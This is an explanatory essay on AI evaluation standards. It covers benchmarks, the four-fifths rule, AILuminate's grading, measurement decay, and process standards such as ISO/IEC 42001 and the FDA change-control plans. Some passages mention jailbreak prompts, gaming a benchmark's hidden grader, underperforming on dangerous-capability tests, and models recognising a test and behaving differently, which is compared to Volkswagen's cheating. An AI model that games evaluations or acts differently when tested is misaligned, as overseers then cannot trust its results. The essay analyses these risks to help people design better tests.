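# Maintaining Substantive Standards for Evaluating AI Systems

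## What an evaluation standard is and what makes it substantive

An AI evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about what an AI system can do, tends to do or fails to do. Developers run evaluations to see whether a new model is better than the last one, buyers run them to choose between products, and governments increasingly want them done before a system is used on the public. An evaluation standard is a document that sets out a common basis for such testing. Substantive standards set requirements for the system itself, including what the tester must measure and what result is good enough. Other standards list only the steps an organisation must take and record, whatever the system's results. Much of the argument over AI standards is about which kind to write, but this is easy to lose track of because both kinds have the same name.

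### From a test question to a reported score

Most of the numbers in AI announcements come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a medical benchmark might have 1,000 multiple-choice items. The software that runs the test, called the harness, sends each item to the system in a prompt. It then searches the reply for a letter, compares that letter with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. The reported score is the average across all items, so a system that gets 870 right scores 87 per cent.

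Each of those steps involves a choice that can change the score. The tester decides whether the system may reason at length or must answer with a single letter, whether it gets a search tool, and whether to count its first answer or the best of five. A crude harness that looks for "B" will mark "the second option" as wrong. Two laboratories can run the same 1,000 items on the same model and get different scores without either making a mistake.

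Evaluation also depends on validity, the degree to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a test result. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that every claim that one system is better than another needs the qualifier "at some task", which people usually leave off. They recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 got a passing score on the bar exam, although practising law differs from passing the exam. The exam is a tolerable proxy for a human candidate's ability to practise, partly because a person who passes has had to learn a good deal else along the way, but nobody can assume that of a language model.

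An evaluation does not have to use a benchmark. A team of chemists that spends a week trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is doing an evaluation, and so is a school that runs a randomised trial of an AI tutor.

### Three kinds of standard

Abdu and Jacobs quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines a "documentary" standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process". Under this definition, experts in the subject develop the standard, and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes it. "Documentary" means that the standard is written, as opposed to a physical reference such as a calibrated weight. Abdu and Jacobs take three features from the definition: the content is technical, its writers agree on it by consensus, and the consensus gets its standing from domain experts and often from a standards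 body. A standards body is an organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the best known, that writes standards by an agreed consensus procedure.

By this definition a popular benchmark is not a standard. A handful of researchers can publish one in the spring and half the industry may be reporting scores on it by the autumn, without anyone having agreed that the items are the right ones or that any particular score is enough. (Abdu and Jacobs' larger complaint is that AI companies borrow the authority of standards for tests that never went through the process.)

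The definition does not specify what the document must contain, and standards differ greatly in their content. The examples below come from the catalogue of AI standards in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

- A procedural standard states which steps an organisation must take and record, whatever the system's results. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, is one.
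- A test-method standard fixes how to measure something but sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, for instance, contains methods for assessing how well machine-learning models classify things.
- A substantive standard states what the tester must measure in the system and what result is good enough. IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineers' association IEEE, comes near to this, with measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

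IEEE 7001 comes close, but someone else still has to decide which level a given robot needs. It does set thresholds between its levels. A threshold is the result that separates a pass from a fail, or one grade from the next. The other two documents set none. A laboratory can follow TS 4213 exactly and report that a classifier is right 55 per cent of the time, and a company can run an orderly management system around a mediocre product. A certificate of conformity with either document therefore carries less information about the product than a buyer might suppose, though this is not a defect in the documents.

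Laws are often incomplete in a similar way. Agarwal and Nene observe that the EU's AI Act may require a fairness assessment of a high-risk system without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools to use.

### What a full substantive standard has to fix

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud when no standard exists for an acceptable false-positive rate (the share of honest cases that the system flags), for adequate human review, or for accuracy across demographic groups. A standard for the false-positive rate alone would need eight parts. The entries on the right are invented.

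| Part | What it might contain for a fraud screen |
| --- | --- |
| Claim at issue | The system rarely flags honest claimants |
| System under test | The exact model version and settings that the agency uses, before any human review |
| Data | 10,000 past claims that investigators have confirmed as honest and that the vendor has never held |
| Run conditions | One pass per claim, with the same information that the system gets in daily use |
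| Scoring rule | Honest claims flagged, divided by all honest claims tested |
| Threshold | At most 1 per cent |
| Allowed uncertainty | The whole 95 per cent confidence interval must lie at or below 1 per cent |
| Conditions for retesting | After every model update or change in benefit rules, and at least once a year |

People argue over the threshold, but it does little without the other seven parts. If the standard doesn't specify the data, the vendor can test on easy claims. If it doesn't specify the system under test, the result may be for a version that the agency stopped using last year.

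The entry on uncertainty also affects how much data the tester has to collect. If the system flags 8 of 1,000 honest claims, the measured rate is 0.8 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent limit. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 0.5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. If the system flags 80 of 10,000 claims, the rate is the same, but the upper end of the interval falls just under 1 per cent.

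The wording of the claim matters just as much, because a system can meet the threshold on average while treating one group much worse. If it flags 5.5 per cent of honest people in a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, the overall rate is exactly 1 per cent, even though the system flags honest people in that group eleven times as often. A standard meant to protect that group needs a claim about that group, with its own data and threshold.

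Run conditions matter most in tests of general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. A low score is the good result in these tests, and a tester can get one by not trying very hard. So the standard has to specify the elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, attempts and other effort that testers put into bringing out what the system can do.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment law had a substantive standard, including a numerical threshold, long before employers scored résumés by machine. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities by race, sex and other protected categories. The statute does not define a disparity or a fair test, as Just Security notes, or specify how an employer should prove that a test is fair. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Department of Labor, the Department of Justice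 and the Civil Service Commission (since succeeded by the Office of Personnel Management) supplied the missing content in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines are substantive, though no standards body was involved, because they set out how to measure pass rates by group, what gap counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

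Under the four-fifths rule, an employer divides each group's pass rate on a test by the highest group's pass rate. A ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. If 60 of 100 applicants pass in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which falls below the threshold. If 48 had passed in the second group, the ratio would have been 0.80, which meets it.

The rule fixes the quantity, the comparison and the threshold, so an employer cannot pick whichever definition of disparity makes its test look best. An employer can still defend a flagged test with a validation study showing that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also takes judgement to decide how strong the link to job performance must be and, to a degree, whether to flag the test. The guidelines allow a smaller gap to count when it is statistically and practically significant,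 and a larger one to be disregarded when it is based on small numbers.

That last allowance is necessary because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. With the same pass rates as in the example but only 20 people in each group, 12 pass in one and 9 in the other, and the ratio is still 0.75. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about four times in ten, compared with about four times in a hundred for groups of 100. With ten people in each group, a test that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of passing will violate the four-fifths rule about 56 per cent of the time. With very large samples, the rule can miss differences that are very unlikely to arise by chance. For example, with 10,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 50 and 45 per cent give a ratio of 0.9, which the rule doesn't flag.

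The rule is also harder to apply to machine-learning tools. The agencies wrote it for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests, which have fixed questions and usually a fixed pass mark. Many AI hiring tools instead rank applicants, and a recruiter reads down the list until they have enough candidates. Suppose a tool ranks 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. If the top 20 contains 14 from one group and 6 from the other, the ratio is 0.43. If the top 100 contains 54 and 46, it is 0.85. So whether the rule flags the same tool, with the same applicants, depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads.

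AI screening tools are also harder to validate. A study of a paper test stays relevant as long as the questions and the job stay the same, but a vendor may retrain a model several times a year, and each version is arguably a new test. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI screens can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain, which makes that question hard to answer. Neither the EEOC nor Congress has produced specifications for these tools comparable to those of 1978. According to Just Security, the companies that run the tools are filling the gap, and their internal documents are coming to define what Title VII requires in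 practice.

### The guidelines in 2026

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from its personnel regulations, saying the guidelines encourage race-conscious decisions. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures.

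The EEOC acted last. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC, in its regulatory agenda, projected a final rescission in November, effective January 2027, and said other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WGAU, reports that the commission rescinded "nearly 50-year-old guidelines" on hiring and promotion in December, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines.

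Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions, which cover practices that disadvantage a group regardless of the employer's intent, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Former agency leaders also dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has treated these provisions as enforceable for years, and that the department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Employers therefore still have a legal duty but are losing the official guidance on how to measure compliance with it.

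One argument from this dispute applies to any threshold. At the December meeting, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual workforce demographics from larger employers. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said that employers who expect scrutiny of a reported disparity have an incentive to manage the number. She was talking about the reports, not the four-fifths rule, but a developer with a benchmark score to reach has much the same incentive. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, answered that without the data, discrimination would continue and become harder to prove.

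People who work on AI standards hold three main views about what those standards should specify. Some want substantive requirements with thresholds, because without them each developer decides for itself what is good enough. Others want standards to set out the process an organisation must follow, because a sound process can still apply after the technology that a threshold was written for has been replaced. A third group wants to agree on how to measure first, and to set limits only when the measurements are good enough to support them.

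## The case for substantive requirements

Supporters of substantive requirements think a standard defeats its purpose if it lets the company that built the system decide what is good enough. Opponents can reply that the United States tried to write detailed software requirements decades ago and mostly gave up.

### How NIST stopped setting requirements

American lawmakers who want a software standard usually turn to NIST. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2025) argues that this trust is misplaced. Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, finds that NIST's recent risk management frameworks "disavow concrete metrics or outcomes" and rely on voluntary participation. In Choi's view, the frameworks allow such a broad range of practices that they are not standards in the usual sense.

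This matters more because legislators have begun to attach legal protection to frameworks that would otherwise be only advice. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Suppose customers sue a retailer over a breach, arguing that its security was unreasonable. The retailer can answer that its programme conforms to a framework, but if that framework requires no particular result, the court has little to compare the programme with.

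In 1965 Congress told NIST to develop uniform federal standards for data-processing equipment, and NIST set up a series called the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). It published 27 in the first ten years, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape, punch cards and codes for counties. NIST estimated that developing a new standard took it three years alone and five with an outside standards group.

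The 1972 standard for the programming language COBOL was an early success. NIST checked whether vendors' compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) followed it, and COBOL became the leading language in the federal government. But NIST didn't issue standards for FORTRAN and BASIC until 1980. It wanted government software to use only approved languages, while companies such as Microsoft and Apple were moving to more capable, unapproved ones. Agencies often ignored the rule or waived it informally, and later they turned to commercial software instead of writing their own. Congress cut back NIST's role from the late 1980s, and between 1997 and 2015 NIST issued only seven Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). When a series of executive orders brought it back into the field from 2013, it wrote voluntary frameworks.

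The encryption standards did better. Six of the nine FIPS that NIST still maintained when Choi wrote were about cryptography. Choi attributes this success to the encryption standards' narrow scope.

Choi argues that software practice is too varied for uniform federal mandates, and that the best evidence of this is NIST's own retreat from setting requirements. Choi therefore does not conclude that NIST should go back to setting them. Anyone who cites Choi on what the frameworks lack also has to address this explanation for the gap. The encryption standards suggest a partial answer, which is to write requirements for narrow tasks.

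### A test for regulators

Just Security proposes testing any AI rule or standard by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider's compliance against something other than the provider's own choices. A rule that a system must be "sufficiently accurate" fails this test because the provider picks the data, the measure and the limit, and the regulator reads the provider's account of them. A procedural standard passes in a limited sense, since the regulator can check the provider's steps against the list but has nothing to check the results against.

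The best-known case in the article is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to score benefit claims for fraud risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those whose parents had immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or described adequate human review. According to Just Security, this is why nothing outside the authority forced a correction before the harm built up.

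That last step is an inference. A limit on false positives works only if someone measures them by reviewing a sample of cases to find out who was honest, and an agency that believes it is catching fraudsters may not do this. But a standard that required such a review would at least have produced a number that an auditor could request. If it had required a separate number for each group, the disparity would have been hard to miss.

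Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows that regulated companies can want substantive requirements too. The bill left a ministry to define terms such as "high-impact" system in later regulations. Industry, unions, academics and civil society groups objected that they could not evaluate a law whose rules did not exist yet. The bill died in 2025.

Companies' own safety frameworks are not a reliable substitute for substantive requirements. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the campaigning non-profit Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

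### Yoo's five components

The demand for substance also comes from people who worry about too much regulation. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, is mainly interested in getting useful AI products built. One firm may supply the data for a product, another train the model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth sell it to hospitals. Unless these firms are willing to trust each other blindly, each has to verify that the others' work performs as expected, and for that they need an agreed expectation. Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks a standard needs five components:

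- **Substantive performance requirements.** These are requirements that the system itself must meet.
- **Data disclosure.** The developer discloses where the training data came from, how accurate and recent they are, what range they cover and how much of them is synthetic. Models are less reliable outside the range of their training data.
- **Validation methods.** The developer discloses how it tested the system, because any set of tests covers a finite number of situations and the buyer needs to know which.
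- **Protection against attacks.** The developer describes its defences against poisoned training data and malicious prompts, though too much detail would help the attackers.
- **Acceptable levels of risk.** A system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time still makes ten mistakes in a million uses, so the firms need to know how much error to accept.

Only the first and last of these concern what is good enough. The others mostly give the buyer the information to judge it.

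Yoo uses IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on the assumptions in safety-related models for automated driving, as a model. The standard works through seven common driving scenarios rather than giving a general definition of a safe vehicle. It lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and, separately, six that only real-world use can demonstrate. It also identifies seven forms of validation, including formal methods (mathematical proofs about the design), simulation, and tests on closed courses and public roads.

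The split between the 23 and the six is useful for AI generally. An assessor can check the 23 before the vehicle goes on sale, but because of the six, evaluation must continue after approval. Yoo concludes the same for all AI systems, since some behaviour appears only at scale. Yoo doesn't cite any numerical limit from the standard, so the example is a better model for dividing up what to check than for setting a pass mark.

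The fifth component also has a problem. Yoo writes that a standard must state what risk the upstream provider considers acceptable, and leaves downstream firms to decide whether to accept it. This may work between two companies with a contract and engineers on both sides, but it fails the Just Security test because the provider again chooses the limit, and a family flagged by a fraud screen was never party to the contract.

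### AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, has limits that the provider of the tested system does not choose. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to a single message from a malicious or vulnerable user. It covers 12 hazard categories:

| Group | Hazards |
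| --- | --- |
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice (election, financial, health, legal) |

A written assessment standard defines which replies count as violations in each category. A chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and the graders do not check whether the advice is true.

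The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and MLCommons keeps them confidential. Developers can practise on another 12,000 from the same pool. Half the prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and the rest imitate a user who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher.

Several language models then act as a jury and classify each reply as violating or not. MLCommons trained some of these models on replies that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It also keeps the jury's make-up secret, because a developer who knew it could build the same jury into its product, block every reply the jury would classify as violating, and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe.

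In June 2026 MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as v1.0, with the same grading scale. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which adds attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, uses the same grade boundaries.

### From a violation rate to a grade

The score is the percentage of replies that violate the assessment standard. Every grade except the top one depends on the ratio of this score to that of a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse score as the reference.

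Suppose a chatbot gives 216 violating replies to the 12,000 prompts, a rate of 1.8 per cent. If the two best accessible systems have rates of 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, the reference is 1.5 per cent. The ratio is 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2, so the grade is Good. The table below gives the official boundaries and the number of violating replies each allows at two reference rates. The reference rates are invented because Ghosh and colleagues do not publish the real one.

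| Grade | Boundary | Violating replies, reference at 1.5% | Violating replies, reference at 0.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | Rate of 0.1% or less | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | 13–90 | 13–36 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 91–269 | 37–107 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 270–539 | 108–215 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 540 or more | 216 or more |

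If small open models improve until the reference is 0.9 per cent, the same chatbot has a ratio of 2.0 and drops to Fair. At 0.6 per cent, its ratio is 3.0 and it drops to Poor, although it still gives 216 violating replies.

Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise as the reference improves, which they expect it to do over time, so that no committee has to guess how good chatbots will be in two years. Because of the way MLCommons picks the reference, at least two accessible systems always earn Good or better, which shows that the requirement can be met. But because the standard changes, a grade means little without its date. MLCommons makes developers publish the benchmark version with any result and declare results from retired versions obsolete.

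A relative grade also can't establish that a system is safe enough. MLCommons' FAQ *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a grade of Good as corresponding to the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the present state of the art. But if the reference system violated the standard 10 per cent of the time, a chatbot that violated it 14 per cent of the time would be graded Good.

Only Excellent has a fixed limit. The limits for the other grades are relative to a reference, and if the reference were good enough, they would conflict with the fixed one. At a reference rate of 0.05 per cent, a system with 12 violating replies would be rated Excellent and one with 13 would be rated Fair. This is a long way off. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had earned Excellent for safety in that round or in v1.0.

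The jury may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to let as few harmful replies through as possible, so it also flags many harmless ones. They expect this to affect grades much less than scores, because the reference system's score has the same bias. But dividing one score by the other does not cancel the bias. Suppose the jury wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless replies. A system with a true rate of 0.4 per cent then scores about 0.9, and a reference with a true rate of 1.0 per cent scores about 1.5. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the system is graded Good instead of Very Good. A chatbot that never gave a harmful reply would score 0.5 per cent and could not be graded Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a result can span several grades.

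Published grades distinguish between AI systems. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which covers models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good, GPT-4o got Good and the research model OLMo 7b got Poor. Mistral Large got Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output, so a standard has to specify the exact system under test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several frontier models got Very Good or Good grades in ordinary use, but that every model tested had worse safety performance under jailbreak attacks.

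AILuminate does well by the Just Security test, because a regulator could use it to judge a chatbot with prompts, graders and boundaries that the chatbot's provider did not choose. But the regulator would be judging only one property, since a chatbot that refused every request would score very well, and the FAQ says such a system is possible. Providers also don't have to take part. On its French results page, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to leave out the results.

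### Who should choose the number?

Setting a threshold is partly a value judgement, and engineers on a technical committee have no special authority to make it. Suppose the limit on honest claimants wrongly flagged by a fraud screen is tightened from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Fewer innocent people are flagged, but more fraud probably gets through, and nobody can determine by measurement whether that is a good trade. Just Security gives another example from the EU's AI Act, which requires both accuracy and human oversight. The most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee, so somebody has to decide which requirement to prioritise.

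AILuminate is vulnerable to this objection. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that its writers, though a global team, followed US cultural norms and held no public comment period. Yet the writers had to decide questions that cultures answer differently, such as what counts as hate and when sexual content is acceptable.

Supporters mainly reply that if the standard leaves out the number, the provider has to make the value judgement instead, usually in an internal document. The four-fifths rule was also a value judgement, but government agencies made it openly and anyone could argue with it. This is a good argument for publishing the number, but a weaker one for letting a technical committee choose it, because a legislature or an agency could set the limit and leave the test method to the engineers.

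Yoo tries to make the judgement easier by comparing an AI system's risk with that of the real alternative. Following Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, Yoo would judge a self-driving car against a competent, licensed human driver, and a diagnostic tool against a doctor working without one. Zero risk is the wrong baseline, because even low-risk uses would fail it. AILuminate applies a little of this reasoning by generally allowing a chatbot to give out common knowledge that a search engine would, unless the user shows malicious intent.

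The comparison narrows the question, but someone still has to choose what to compare. The Productivity Commission's test is about expected harm, which isn't the same as the error rate. Suppose caseworkers can check 10,000 honest claimants a year and wrongly flag 3 per cent of them, or 300 people. An AI screen wrongly flags only 2 per cent, but it checks 100,000, so it flags 2,000. If each false flag does the same damage, the screen causes more than six times the harm despite its lower error rate.

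### One limit for many uses

Yoo agrees with the objection that one limit cannot suit every use. A single standard for cars, health care, hiring, finance and criminal law would be unrealistic, so Yoo expects each industry to have its own, perhaps with a shared core. Even one industry may need several, as with the seven scenarios in IEEE 2846. AILuminate also allows for differences between uses, but to a lesser extent. Organisations that apply its assessment standard can leave out the contextual hazards, because erotic chat, for example, may be a feature in one product and unacceptable in an app for children. The official test, however, always covers all 12 hazards.

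Sector standards also partly address Choi's objection, since they are narrower than the general software standards that NIST failed to maintain. But they require more standards to be written and updated. When many of its standards covered things like magnetic tape, NIST typically took three to five years to produce one. A company selling a medical chatbot may replace the underlying model several times in that period. Yoo would leave standard-setting to private, voluntary bodies, which can often move faster than governments and can revise a standard without waiting for a new law. But Yoo admits that firms may compete to adopt the weakest voluntary standard.

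## The case for specifying process

A committee that writes a pass mark into a standard has to guess which tests will still be informative when the standard comes out. International standards usually take about three years from first proposal to publication, according to *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Supporters of procedural standards would therefore leave pass marks unspecified and instead fix how an organisation chooses its measures, who has to agree to them and when someone must review them.

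Test methods keep changing. When NIST outlined a general standard for AI testing in 2025, it cited the "extent of flux" in methods as a reason not to prescribe any.

### The measurement trap

The argument so far is only that numbers are hard to keep current. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, goes further and argues that measures decay because people use them to govern.

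The case for specifying process starts with an observation that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Once people know how they are assessed, they work on the measure instead of what it was meant to track. Schools teach to the test, and programmers whose bosses count lines of code write long, repetitive programs.

Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI because training is a form of optimisation. A school that wants better exam results has to work out what earns marks, change its lessons and get its teachers to go along, and people often don't bother. But if benchmark scores feed into the reward that training maximises, the model adapts to the benchmark without anyone having to understand how the benchmark works.

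On this view, better tests help only temporarily. When a benchmark is no longer useful, researchers usually build a harder one or keep the items secret. Gasser and colleagues call this necessary, but they expect developers to optimise for the new benchmark too. A rule that names a particular score will eventually lose its meaning, and it gives no guidance on what to do then.

On this view, rules should specify who takes part in a decision, how those people reach it, and what counts as evidence of safety or harm. One example is a platform that tunes its AI for "user engagement". The AI learns to promote polarising political content because it keeps people scrolling, so engagement rises while users are worse off. Under a process rule, the company would periodically bring together its engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence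 of failure.

Some of this is overstated. Gasser and colleagues write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is going on, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. Most of the adaptation happens between versions, when developers choose training data and keep whichever variant scores best, so people are still involved. (A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which takes no retraining.)

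The engagement example also makes numerical measures look less reliable than they can be, because engagement was a poor proxy for users' welfare from the start. The false-positive rate of a fraud screen is much closer to the harm, and if the tester draws a fresh sample of real claims each time, a vendor has few ways to lower the rate other than flagging fewer honest people. How quickly a measure becomes unreliable depends on how easily a developer can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

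### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Gasser and colleagues compare AI evaluation with the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The company had adapted to the test instead of to its purpose. An AI developer could do the same deliberately, but Gasser and colleagues worry more that a model could learn to do it without anyone telling it to.

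The Volkswagen case is good evidence against relying on one predictable test, but weaker evidence against numerical limits. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The EPA could call the results a violation because it had a limit on nitrogen oxides, and some cars emitted up to 40 times that limit. If the law had only required Volkswagen to hold regular reviews of its emissions, Volkswagen would have been reviewing cars that ran its own software.

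### Three design principles

Gasser and colleagues' first principle is reflexive oversight, which means the people who run an evaluation regularly ask whether its categories still make sense, as well as whether the system meets them. The platform's review panel is an example.

The second is metrics pluralism. Evaluators should keep several measures that constrain each other instead of merging them into one score. For a hiring tool, Gasser and colleagues suggest separate measures of how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up on different sets of data. In an invented example, a tool that scores 80 on all three has the same average as one that scores 95, 55 and 90, but an employer who saw only the average would miss the second tool's low score for selecting groups at equal rates.

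The third is learning from metric decay. Gasser and colleagues borrow a distinction from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In single-loop learning, an organisation replaces a worn-out benchmark with a better one. In double-loop learning, it also asks why the old one seemed adequate. They want oversight bodies to check continually whether their measures still track the intended risks, and they want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date.

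All three principles allow the use of numbers. The hiring tool has three numbers, and somebody still has to decide how unequal the selection rates may be.

### Two process standards in use

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. According to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, the standard covers areas including impact assessments, staff competence, operational planning, monitoring, internal audits and correcting failures.

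The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The table breaks down one requirement from each document, using the earlier fraud screen as the example. The ISO/IEC 42001 wording follows the paraphrase in *AI system verification and validation* by Cyberday, a company that sells compliance software, and the framework wording follows NIST's *Manage*.

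| | ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.4 | NIST framework, Manage 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the organisation must do | Document its procedures for verifying and validating AI systems, and specify how and when it will use them | Determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it |
| What the fraud-screen team might produce | A test plan with its own criteria | A signed decision to deploy, with reasons |
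| What a reviewer can check | Whether the plan exists and the team followed it | Whether someone made the decision and looked at the evidence |
| What the organisation chooses | The measure, the data and the pass mark | All of these, and how much benefit justifies how much harm |

The ISO control has some force because an auditor can hold an organisation to its own criteria. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, explains that internal audits under ISO/IEC 42001 check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's, and whether staff put it into practice. If the team's plan allows at most 1 per cent false positives, an auditor can object to a screen with 3 per cent, but the same screen would pass if the plan allowed 5 per cent. The organisation must monitor its systems, but it also decides how often.

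A certificate doesn't show whether 5 per cent was a sensible choice. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue certificates, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists the management system as what these bodies certify.

Manage 1.1 covers whether the organisation should use AI for the job at all, which a pass mark leaves out. NIST's guidance says that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, and describes weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. A fraud screen could meet a 1 per cent limit and still be a bad idea if a letter asking claimants to check their details would prevent as much overpayment.

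However, the requirement doesn't specify who makes the decision, which Gasser and colleagues would want a rule to settle first, though other parts of the framework deal with roles and responsibilities. The framework also sets no limit on risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences. Under another requirement, Govern 1.3, the amount of risk management depends on the organisation's own risk tolerance, as NIST sets out in a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001. Choi objected to this kind of latitude. NIST is revising the framework, and the new version may need a new name because, as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name*, a White House order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence.

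### Medical devices that change after approval

A process standard can also require an organisation to commit to specific tests before it sees the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. A maker that wants to retrain its software after approval may have to send the FDA a new application, which is slow for a maker that retrains twice a year. With a Predetermined Change Control Plan, the maker describes its intended changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

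The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
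- an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumours in chest scans. Its plan might say that it will retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, and that each new version must find at least 92 per cent of the tumours in 2,000 scans its developers have never seen, with no more false alarms than before. The plan would also assess how retraining could harm patients if it went wrong. The company could release a retrained version without a new application only if it met both conditions. The plan wouldn't cover extending the software to detect heart disease. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

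Gasser and colleagues cite these plans as a working example of reflexive oversight and write that the guidance requires them, but the guidance only makes recommendations. The example also fits their argument poorly. They describe an evaluation framework that is revised in light of experience with the deployed system, which is nearly the reverse of a change control plan, where the device changes but the maker commits to the validation method in advance. That commitment is a good safeguard because it prevents the maker from choosing an easier test after seeing a bad result.

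The tumour plan also has a threshold, and an outside regulator reviewed it. So a procedural rule can produce substantive requirements one product at a time, which avoids the need for a single threshold that fits every device. This approach requires a regulator with the staff and expertise to read each plan, and most uses of AI have no equivalent of the FDA.

### TEVV-Athlon

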